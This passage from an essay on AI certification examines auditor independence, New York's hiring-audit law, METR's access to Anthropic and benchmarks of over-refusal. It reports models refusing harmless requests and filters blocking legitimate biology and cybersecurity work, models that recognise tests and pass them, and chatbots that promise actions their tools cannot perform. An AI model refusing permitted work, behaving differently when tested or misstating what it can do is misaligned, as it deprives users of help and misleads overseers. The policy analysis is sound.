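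Depp is right that no test can prove a system safe in all circumstances, but a certificate can make a much smaller claim. For the refund agent, it might state that version 4.2, with the listed instructions and tools, pays fewer than 1 in 100 fraudulent requests of the kinds seen in the first quarter. It would expire after a year, or earlier if the retailer changed the model or the monthly checks found too many frauds. This is close to Depp's assurance case, except that an independent body would confirm it.

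The remaining dispute is whether a government should be able to block a release that lacks such evidence. The drug analogy does not clearly support Depp, because drug manufacturers validate their processes under legally enforceable rules. His preference for learning through use is reasonable for an agent that overpays refunds, since the retailer can correct the mistake at little cost, but much less reasonable for a system whose first serious failure could kill people.

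An expiry date and a fingerprint also do nothing about a model that recognises tests, since it can pass every renewal. Each remedy works against only some of the causes:

| Remedy | Developer tunes the system to the test | Model recognises the test | System changes | World changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, secret questions | Works | Works only if they look like real use | Finds the change at the next test | Works if the questions are up to date |
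| Reading or offsetting internal activity | Little help | Helps, but not yet reliable | No help | No help |
| Tying the certificate to a version and configuration | No help | No help | Works | No help |
| Expiry and retesting | Works only with new questions | No help unless the test improves | Limits how long a change goes unchecked | Works if the questions are up to date |
| Monitoring real use | Finds visible failures | Finds visible failures | Finds visible failures | Finds visible failures |

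Monitoring can reveal failures from any of the four causes, including some that no test anticipated, but someone may already have been harmed by then. That risk is acceptable when an agent issues a 50-dollar refund, but an agent that can make irreversible transfers needs strict limits on its permissions as well as monitoring.

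## Does certification improve conduct, and what keeps certifiers honest?

Little research compares certified AI systems with uncertified ones, because most certificates are only a year or two old. Environmental audits, website seals and credit ratings have a longer record. In each of these fields, as in most AI certification, the organisation being examined usually chooses and pays the examiner, so an examiner who finds too many faults may lose a customer.

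### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The going rate was about 24,000 rupees (some 480 dollars), although an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping measurements.

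Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old rules, and the other got four changes:

- Assignment. The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
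- Pay. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Repeat measurements. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Bonuses. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

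Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at factories under the old rules. The results for airborne particles show how unreliable the ordinary audits were:

| Share of readings | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, old rules | 7% | 59% |
| Just under the limit, old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Just under the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one in that range, because an unusually clean factory might attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did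 not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones.

Pollution was also lower at the factories with the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the readings). The size of this difference is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

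Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because truthful audits put mainly the dirtiest factories at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent when it exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

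The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if there were no lottery. They tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, so it could not show whether the engineers would eventually collude with the auditors.

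### Websites that wanted a seal

Even an honest certifier can end up with untrustworthy customers. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 leading websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the certified sites as untrustworthy, but only 2.5 per cent of the others. These figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to hold the seal. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* reports that it also remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

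The explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it was least meant for. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown shop with something to hide may gain a great deal. Suppose 250 of 10,000 websites are dishonest, and 10 per cent of the honest sites and 30 per cent of the dishonest ones apply for a seal. The certifier then receives applications from 975 honest sites and 75 dishonest ones, so applicants are almost three times as likely to be dishonest as websites in general. The certifier has to reject 50 of the 75 dishonest sites, and none of the honest ones, just to make the sites with its seal as trustworthy as a website picked at random.

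TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, since 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result. Rejecting 12 per cent of applicants does little good unless most of those rejected are dishonest. And TRUSTe may have improved every site it certified and still certified a worse group than average, because the sites that applied were worse to begin with. Edelman's study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide for customers, but it doesn't show that certification made anyone behave worse.

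TRUSTe could also have objected that it certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for a wider range of problems, though customers who saw a "trust" seal probably didn't draw that distinction. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He found that a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, BBBOnline, had a little value. He attributed part of the problem to certifiers earning a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection (Edelman (2006)).

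AI certificates may attract a similar mix of applicants. An unknown start-up gains more from a certificate for its agent than Microsoft does, whether the start-up's agent is good or bad. To avoid TRUSTe's problem, a scheme needs at least one requirement that a careless developer finds hard to meet, such as a test with a published maximum failure rate.

### Did the certificate help, or was the company already good?

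Studies of management standards, by contrast, usually risk overstating the effect of certification. Well-run companies find it easier to meet the requirements, so certified companies may do better than others even if certification changes nothing.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tried to isolate the effect of certification by matching companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching is a sensible method, but it can only account for differences that appear in the data. For example, a company might seek certification because it expects a big contract, then grow because of the contract. Survival and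 sales are also weak evidence of whether a company's products got better.

ISO 14001 is the equivalent standard for environmental management, and it sets no numerical limits on pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,700 American facilities and corrected statistically for the fact that each one chose whether to seek certification. They found that certification improved compliance with government pollution rules. The correction relies on assumptions that nobody can fully check, so this is weaker evidence than a study that assigned certification by lottery would provide.

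The result is still encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which is built on the same idea. But the American facilities already faced legal limits on pollution, which the management system could help them meet. Most AI systems face no comparable limits, so companies set their own targets.

### Credit ratings and valuable customers

A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how this affects the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at the same agency that judged the same kind of complex security. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team with closer links to the business, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged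 investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Neither study assigned customers at random, but a general difference in method between the agencies does not easily explain the second study's result, because such a difference would not grow with the value of the customer. The result suggests that a certifier's dependence on particular customers matters, as well as the fact that those customers pay it. An AI certifier that gets 40 per cent of its income from one developer will find it hard to fail that developer. An accreditation body could ask certifiers for this percentage and set a maximum. The first study supports giving follow-up audits to staff who have no part in winning the customer's business.

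### New York's law on hiring tools

The best-studied compulsory AI audits are in New York City. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent "bias audit" and publish the results. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

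An early search by Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found published results from only five companies. In a larger study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students examined the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of a tool.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tool. Others may have used one but decided that it fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers make this decision themselves and don't have to publish their reasons. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish an employer with nothing to audit from one that is hiding a bad result, an ambiguity the study calls "null compliance". Requiring every employer to declare in a register whether it used a tool, and why it thought the law did or did not apply, would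 remove much of the uncertainty. The EU similarly requires providers that claim an exception from its high-risk rules to register and keep a record of their reasons.

The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.5 can stop using the tool, or give its recruiters a larger part in hiring decisions and then argue that the law no longer applies. Applicants may benefit in either case, but the employer never publishes the ratio.

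In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper. The department also did little to look for violations on its own initiative. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC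 Promises Improvements*.

These reviews counted documents and violations, so they cannot show whether hiring became fairer. Even perfect compliance would leave large gaps, because an audit that covers only sex and race can miss problems like the two that Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes. In one, a reporter answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. In the other, a tutoring company settled a lawsuit over software said to reject women over 55 and men over 60.

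Gujarat and New York had opposite weaknesses. Gujarat's regulator was willing to punish factories but received false reports. New York's law could produce useful figures, but hardly anyone checked whether employers had published them.

### What METR was allowed to see and publish

An examiner also needs access to the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

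To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR estimated how fast the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks. It put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This was an assessment rather than a certification, because METR had no written requirement to judge the company against.

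Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on what was missing. METR opens the report by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

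The British Parliament could not check METR's work either. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted in the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

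The reason for the redactions may well be sound. If AI is developing dangerously fast, publishing information on how to speed it up would add to the danger. But a company could also give this reason to hide something embarrassing, and an outsider could not tell whether it was doing so.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May it concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and badly framed questions (METR (2026)). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic allowed both disagreements to be published.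 In October the company announced that it was giving METR's team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)).

These terms remove the fee, which was the main source of trouble in Gujarat, but the company still controls access. METR's assessments of Anthropic are valuable largely because Anthropic lets it in, and a company that can withdraw access has some influence over its evaluator. A legal right of access would protect the evaluator better than the company's good intentions.

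A more basic difficulty, according to the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, is that companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is therefore premature to talk of "auditing" such risks, and that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This makes the redactions more harmful. Outsiders can accept a laboratory's figure for lead in drinking water without seeing the raw data because the method is well established. METR's conclusions rest on evidence that had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers could have helped to choose between them.

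### Who is qualified to assess AI?

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees. The department could not say how good their work was. Certificates of competence existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

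The government compared three ways to improve the quality of assessments: certifying or registering individual assessors, as with dentists and lawyers; certifying their procedures, such as a method for a bias audit; and accrediting assessment firms. It preferred to start with individual assessors, and planned a group of experts and professional bodies to work out which skills they need. It thought the market was too immature for the other two options. Best practice was still changing, so certifying a procedure might imply agreement that did not exist and make the procedure harder to improve. The process could also be slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, a cybersecurity scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. Even for individual assessors, the government warned in the roadmap that creating a regulated professional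 body immediately might be premature.

The roadmap also lists what assessors may need to see: the system's requirements, its training data and outputs, the model and its parameters, the procedures for monitoring and changing it, and records of how the company manages it. Not every assessment needs all of these. Companies worry about exposing trade secrets, and one remedy is to let assessors run tests in a secure environment without taking the model or the data away. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this.

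The government that wrote the roadmap left office in 2026. The roadmap's analysis of skills and access remains useful, but the Gujarat case is a reason not to expect too much from qualifications. The auditors there had degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator had approved them. They knew how to measure pollution but had good commercial reasons not to. None of the roadmap's three routes changes who chooses or pays the assessor.

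### Lotteries, shared funds and repeat tests for AI

Repeat tests are the easiest part of the Gujarat system to transfer. A certifier could keep a frozen copy of each agent it tests, and a second laboratory could retest a random fifth of the copies. If a laboratory falsified five reports in a year, the chance that at least one of those agents would be retested is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Honest results would still vary by chance. For an agent that fails 4 per cent of the time, one laboratory might count 20 failures in 500 trials and another 30. But chance would be very unlikely to explain why the first laboratory reported 5 failures when the second found 30.

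Repeating a management-system audit is harder, because the auditor has to judge procedures instead of reading a meter. A second auditor can look at the same records and interview other employees, but two honest auditors may still disagree about whether a risk assessment was thorough. A scheme could compare each auditor's reports with what happened later. If companies approved by one auditor keep having incidents that a proper review would have prevented, the accreditation body should find out why.

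Assigning auditors by lot requires someone who can make companies accept the result. Gujarat's factories had no choice, because the law required an audit. The EU could assign notified bodies by lot to the AI systems that need one, but the AI Act lets the provider choose. In a voluntary scheme, a company that dislikes the auditor it draws can look for an easier certificate elsewhere. The scheme's owner could still risk a lottery if large buyers insisted on its certificate. AIUC also runs the tests and sells the insurance, so its draw and repeat tests would be convincing only if an outside body ran them.

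Changing auditors every year would also be wasteful where an auditor needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, for instance when a financial auditor must get to know a client's books. An auditor of AI systems might serve for three years, with a fee fixed at the start and no chance of an extension, so that it would have nothing to gain by pleasing the company.

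There may be too few competent assessors of the most capable models for a lottery to make much difference. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while Anthropic named three outside evaluators in October 2026 and was talking to several others. A more practical check would be to let a second team see the unredacted evidence, under the same duty of confidentiality, and publish whether it reached the same conclusions. That would have given Byrne's committee a second opinion without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

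## Do safety standards discourage useful behaviour?

An honest auditor can enforce only the requirements a standard contains. If those requirements cover only harmful answers, a developer can meet them by making a system answer fewer questions.

### Two limits instead of one

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets 10,000 questions a month about dangerous doses from people with good reasons to ask, such as parents whose child has swallowed something, and 100 from people who want to hurt somebody. Suppose also that a safety standard lets the chatbot fulfil at most 5 per cent of harmful requests. A chatbot that refuses every question would pass with a perfect score but help none of the 10,000 people with good reasons to ask.

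The developer can choose how cautious the chatbot is. In this invented example, there are five settings:

| Setting | Harmful requests fulfilled | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 (100%) | 0 |
| Lenient | 20 (20%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Moderate | 5 (5%) | 200 (2%) |
| Strict | 1 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 10,000 (100%) |

On a graph with needless refusals along the bottom and harmful answers up the side, these settings form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. The first 50 needless refusals prevent 80 harmful answers, while the last 9,000 prevent only one. A limit on harmful answers is a horizontal line, and every setting on or below it passes, including the one at the far right that refuses everything. A limit on needless refusals adds a vertical line, so only settings in the box at the bottom left pass. If the limits are 5 per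 cent and 2 per cent respectively, only the moderate setting passes.

Where to put the two lines depends on how bad each error is. If a harmful answer does r times as much damage as a needless refusal, the cost of a setting is:

r × (harmful requests fulfilled) + (legitimate requests refused)

Let r be how many times worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Moving from the lenient to the moderate standard prevents 15 harmful answers and causes 150 more needless refusals, so it is worthwhile if r is above 10. Moving from moderate to strict prevents 4 more harmful answers and causes 800 more needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if r is above 200. Refusing everything is best only if r is above 9,000. A committee that sets r at 50 should choose the moderate limits of 5 and 2 per cent, while one that sets it at 1,000 should choose the strict limits of 1 and 10 per cent. If harmful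 requests were ten times rarer, each of these thresholds would be ten times higher.

Any pair of pass marks implies a range for r, so a committee could publish the value it had in mind and let others dispute it.

### What the benchmarks found

Researchers call needless refusals "over-refusal". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. A model may refuse to answer it because of the word "kill".

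XSTest, the first benchmark for over-refusal, had 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. In its tests of 32 models, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more safe requests, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench*.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a later audit of 21 open-weight models, mostly small and old by current standards, found almost no correlation between the two errors, refusing safe requests and giving unsafe answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8 per cent of the safe requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 per cent of the toxic ones. For Airavata, an Indian model, the figures were 40.7 and 11.7 per cent. The pharmacy's curve describes one system at different settings, whereas the audit compares models of different quality.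 A standard that limits both errors would reject Airavata at any plausible pass marks and would require no changes to Qwen.

The AI judges that graded the answers in this audit agreed closely on what counted as an over-refusal, but much less on what counted as harmful, so the limit on refusals may be the easier one to apply. An average refusal rate can also hide refusals that mostly affect particular groups. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. A standard could apply its limit to each group of users separately, as the delivery test did with stakes and partners.

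Newer benchmarks concentrate on biology, where refusing harmless requests and helping with dangerous ones can both do harm. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous germ, or one that governments control, such as a toxin. Nineteen models refused anywhere from under 1 to about 95 per cent of these prompts. To distinguish good judgement from general caution, the researchers used Youden's J, the share of the most dangerous tasks that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones that it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dangerous tasks.

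J has two weaknesses as a pass mark. It weights both errors equally, so the pharmacy's moderate setting (0.93) would score higher than the strict one (0.89) even if a harmful answer were 1,000 times worse than a refusal. It also counts refusal as correct for every task in the most dangerous group, although those prompts describe legitimate research.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on questions written by experts, 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer for anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4 per cent of the questions it should refuse, but it answered only 76.3 per cent of those it should answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused just 5.6 per cent of the first group and answered nearly all of the second. Most of the harmless questions that the strict models refused were close to a dangerous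 subject, rather than about biology in general.

When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro several weeks later, it refused 73.5 per cent of the dangerous questions, up from 45.5 per cent, while its answers to the harmless ones changed by no more than about 2 points. Google had apparently added a filter around the model. This is good evidence that a developer can make a system much safer in this field with little effect on legitimate users, at least if the system was permissive to begin with.

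These benchmarks show how a developer could meet a one-sided standard. None of them compared certified systems with uncertified ones, so they don't show whether any existing standard has made systems refuse more.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports both errors in seven languages. The company tested the model alone and on claude.ai, its public website, where standing instructions tell the model how to behave:

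| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, model alone | 0.01% | 3.06% |
| Fable 5.1, model alone | 0% | 5.33% |
| Fable 5, on claude.ai | 0.59% | 0.46% |
| Fable 5.1, on claude.ai | 0.34% | 0.47% |

On claude.ai, the newer model refused harmless requests about two-fifths less often than its predecessor and gave harmful answers about as often. Without the site's instructions, the newer model helped with more harmful requests than its predecessor, which already refused almost no harmless requests. A business that builds its own product on the model could therefore get a different balance between needless refusals and harmful answers.

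These tests also left out Anthropic's separate filters for biology and cybersecurity, the fields where Fable users have met most of the refusals. In June 2026 the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its questions in those two fields, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that the system sent about 8 per cent of its tasks to an older model. In August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent but kept those on work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters block fewer legitimate tasks than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5. A certifier has to test the whole service, because a filter may block many harmless requests even if the model itself would refuse none.

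Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Developers can ease the trade-off by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A standard could set separate pass marks for models offered to the public and to verified users. Simply telling a model about one's credentials may increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more questions about criminal law when the prompt stated a legal authority for asking.

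Needless refusals matter more for agents than for chatbots because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step of an automated research project stops all of it. If an agent needs 20 steps and has a 2 per cent chance of refusing each one, it fails to finish 33 per cent of its jobs (1 − 0.98²⁰). A limit on needless refusals that suits the pharmacy's chatbot would be far too loose for such an agent.

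Developers already have a commercial reason to reduce over-refusal, and Anthropic loosened its biology filters though no standard required it to. That weakens the case for a second limit when the person refused is also the developer's customer. The pharmacy, however, may never hear from a parent who got no answer and closed the window. It could buy the chatbot with the better safety score and not notice that its own customers were going without answers.

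### Prescribing a design or setting a result

A standard can prescribe how to build something or what it has to achieve. For a fire door, a design requirement might be "made of steel at least 2 millimetres thick", and a performance requirement might be "withstands fire for one hour". Somebody who invents a lighter material that withstands fire for two hours can sell doors made of it under the performance requirement but not under the design requirement.

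A design requirement might make the pharmacy's chatbot use a filter that blocks every message containing a listed word, such as "overdose". A developer who finds a better way to recognise dangerous requests would still have to run the filter, so parents would still get refusals. A performance requirement that allows at most 5 per cent harmful answers and 2 per cent needless refusals lets the developer drop the filter and use any method that meets those limits. Cihon and colleagues' example of a compulsory dataset that becomes outdated shows the same fault in design rules.

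Performance requirements depend on good tests, though, and some results are too rare to test or too easy for a system to fake under observation. In those cases, a design rule, such as a spending limit built into the payment system, is more reliable. Design rules also suit small developers who can follow instructions but cannot afford a large test.

A standard can set a required result and also describe one design that counts as meeting it. Developers who want certainty can follow the design, and others can test their own method. EU product law similarly lets companies follow a harmonised standard or show compliance another way. Neither kind of requirement helps if the standard measures the wrong things. For example, "fulfil no harmful requests" is a performance requirement, but a system could meet it by refusing every request.

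### Why nobody can certify against ISO/IEC TR 21221

The two limits prevent a useless system from passing, but they do not require a system to do much good. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (TR 21221:2025) is a 25-page technical report wholly about "beneficial AI systems". Its premise is that people perceive a system as beneficial when it works as designed, is trustworthy, and serves a responsible purpose that creates lasting net value for those it affects. It covers the people who make a system, those who use it, and outsiders it affects.

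The report describes eight kinds of benefit: functional, personal, societal, cultural, intellectual, economic, environmental and social. In principle, value is benefit minus cost, but the two often have no common unit. ISO/IEC ask how anyone could weigh the cultural benefit of preserving a nearly lost language against the cost of developing and running the model that does it. They recommend treating value as a set of separate components and suggest giving some harms such a high cost that no benefit can outweigh them.

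A certifier needs a requirement that a system can fail, and TR 21221 has none. It sets no minimum benefit and prescribes no method of measuring one, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether the pharmacy's chatbot is beneficial, and both conclusions would be consistent with the report. The definition in an earlier draft would not have helped much. INCITS's *Standards Activity for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, from the American committee that took part in the drafting, explained that a benefit had to be intentional. An auditor can check what a developer intended, but that does not show whether anyone benefited.

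The report's examples are more useful to someone writing a standard. One is a system that uses ultrasound scans to find defects in wind turbine blades. It finds more than 95 per cent of them. Human inspectors then examine only the parts it flags, less than 20 per cent of a blade, so an inspector can check four or five blades a day instead of one. A committee could require such a system to find at least 95 per cent of defects and flag no more than 20 per cent of the blade. A system that flagged everything would miss no defects but would fail, because it would save the inspector no work.

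ISO/IEC note that some of the benefits they list match the areas of well-being in IEEE 7010-2020, such as health, education, community, work and satisfaction with life. IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice from an association of engineers, so it advises developers on how to assess a system's effect on well-being but sets no minimum score.

The biology benchmarks were made for research, but they come closer to positive criteria, and their tests are specific enough that a system could fail them. Marshall and colleagues propose 144 questions that a model should never refuse. Weidener and colleagues expect a well-designed model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of plainly harmful prompts, and they call a J above 0.6 high.

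### Two possible duties to help

A standard could go further and require a system to help in certain situations, such as emergencies, without being asked. Suppose a father tells a pharmacy's chatbot that his daughter has swallowed a bottle of tablets and is hard to wake. A chatbot that replies "I can't discuss dangerous doses" avoids giving a harmful answer, but this standard would require it to give him the emergency number and connect him to a pharmacist.

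This duty also needs two limits. A standard could require the chatbot to hand over at least 95 per cent of emergencies and at most 1 per cent of other conversations. If 100 of 100,000 conversations a month are emergencies, a chatbot that just meets both limits would send the pharmacist 95 real cases and 999 needless ones. At ten minutes each, the needless ones would take about 166 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the chatbot handed over 10 per cent of other conversations, the needless cases would take about ten full-time staff, and staff who mostly saw false alarms might stop answering quickly.

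The tester should also check that a person answers, including at three in the morning. Tang and colleagues found that models often promise things that their tools cannot do. A chatbot that says "I'm connecting you now" when nobody is there to answer may be worse than one that gives only the telephone number.

In the second example, a nurse asks an assistant to translate a leaflet in which a misplaced decimal point makes a child's dose ten times too high. The assistant could do exactly what she asked by translating the leaflet accurately, including the mistake. A duty to warn would also require it to tell her about the mistake.

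To test whether an assistant warns users about errors it can find, a certifier could ask it to translate 400 leaflets, without mentioning that 200 of them contain one dangerous error each. The certifier would then ask a fresh copy of the assistant to check the same leaflets for errors. Suppose the copy finds 180 of the 200 errors, but the assistant mentioned only 90 of those while translating, which is half the warnings it could have given. A pass mark might be 90 per cent of the errors it can find, with false warnings on at most 5 per cent of the correct leaflets. The standard would also need a minimum for the errors found when asked, say 160, or an assistant that notices almost nothing could pass.

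The assistant should still deliver the translation and leave the dose as written, because a silent correction could introduce a new mistake. The duty to warn makes sense for errors that could injure someone or cost a lot of money. If it extended to spelling and style, users would soon ignore the warnings.

### Is benefit too contested to require?

People disagree about what counts as a benefit. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests, some of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use but explained how to inject more safely. Many public health workers would call that advice a benefit. A standards committee that required AI systems to provide "benefit" in general would have to settle such disputes for everyone.

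People disagree about what counts as harm, just as they do about what counts as benefit, yet standards already restrict harm. Committees can start with cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as telling a father where to get help for a child who will not wake up. This argument supports narrow duties but not a general requirement to improve people's lives, and disputed cases are better left to legislators or to the people affected.

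Benefit also depends on context. A detailed answer about growing a virus may help a vaccine researcher but endanger everybody else, and a warning that helps a nurse may annoy a pharmacist who has already spotted the error. A certificate can partly address this by naming the uses and users it covers. This approach will work less well for general-purpose assistants, which serve both nurses and pharmacists and often cannot tell which is asking.

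The objection about paternalism is harder to answer. An assistant required to improve its users' health might refuse to order a cake, or might keep bringing up their weight. The two duties above avoid most of this because they only require the system to offer information or a human contact. The nurse can ignore the warning or turn such warnings off, and the father can decline to speak to the pharmacist. A committee would still have to decide what the chatbot should do if he declines and his daughter remains in danger. Calling an ambulance without his consent might save her life, but the chatbot would need to be able to find out where its users live and act against their wishes.

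## Can standards make cooperation between AI agents more likely?

A standard could make cooperation between AI agents more likely by changing the conditions under which they interact, so that cooperating is profitable for their owners. Warning a nurse about a wrong dose costs an assistant's owner almost nothing, but cooperating with another company's agent can be expensive, because that agent may take the benefit and give nothing back. If a standard only required agents to cooperate, the owners who followed it would lose money to those who didn't.

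### Two agents at a loading bay

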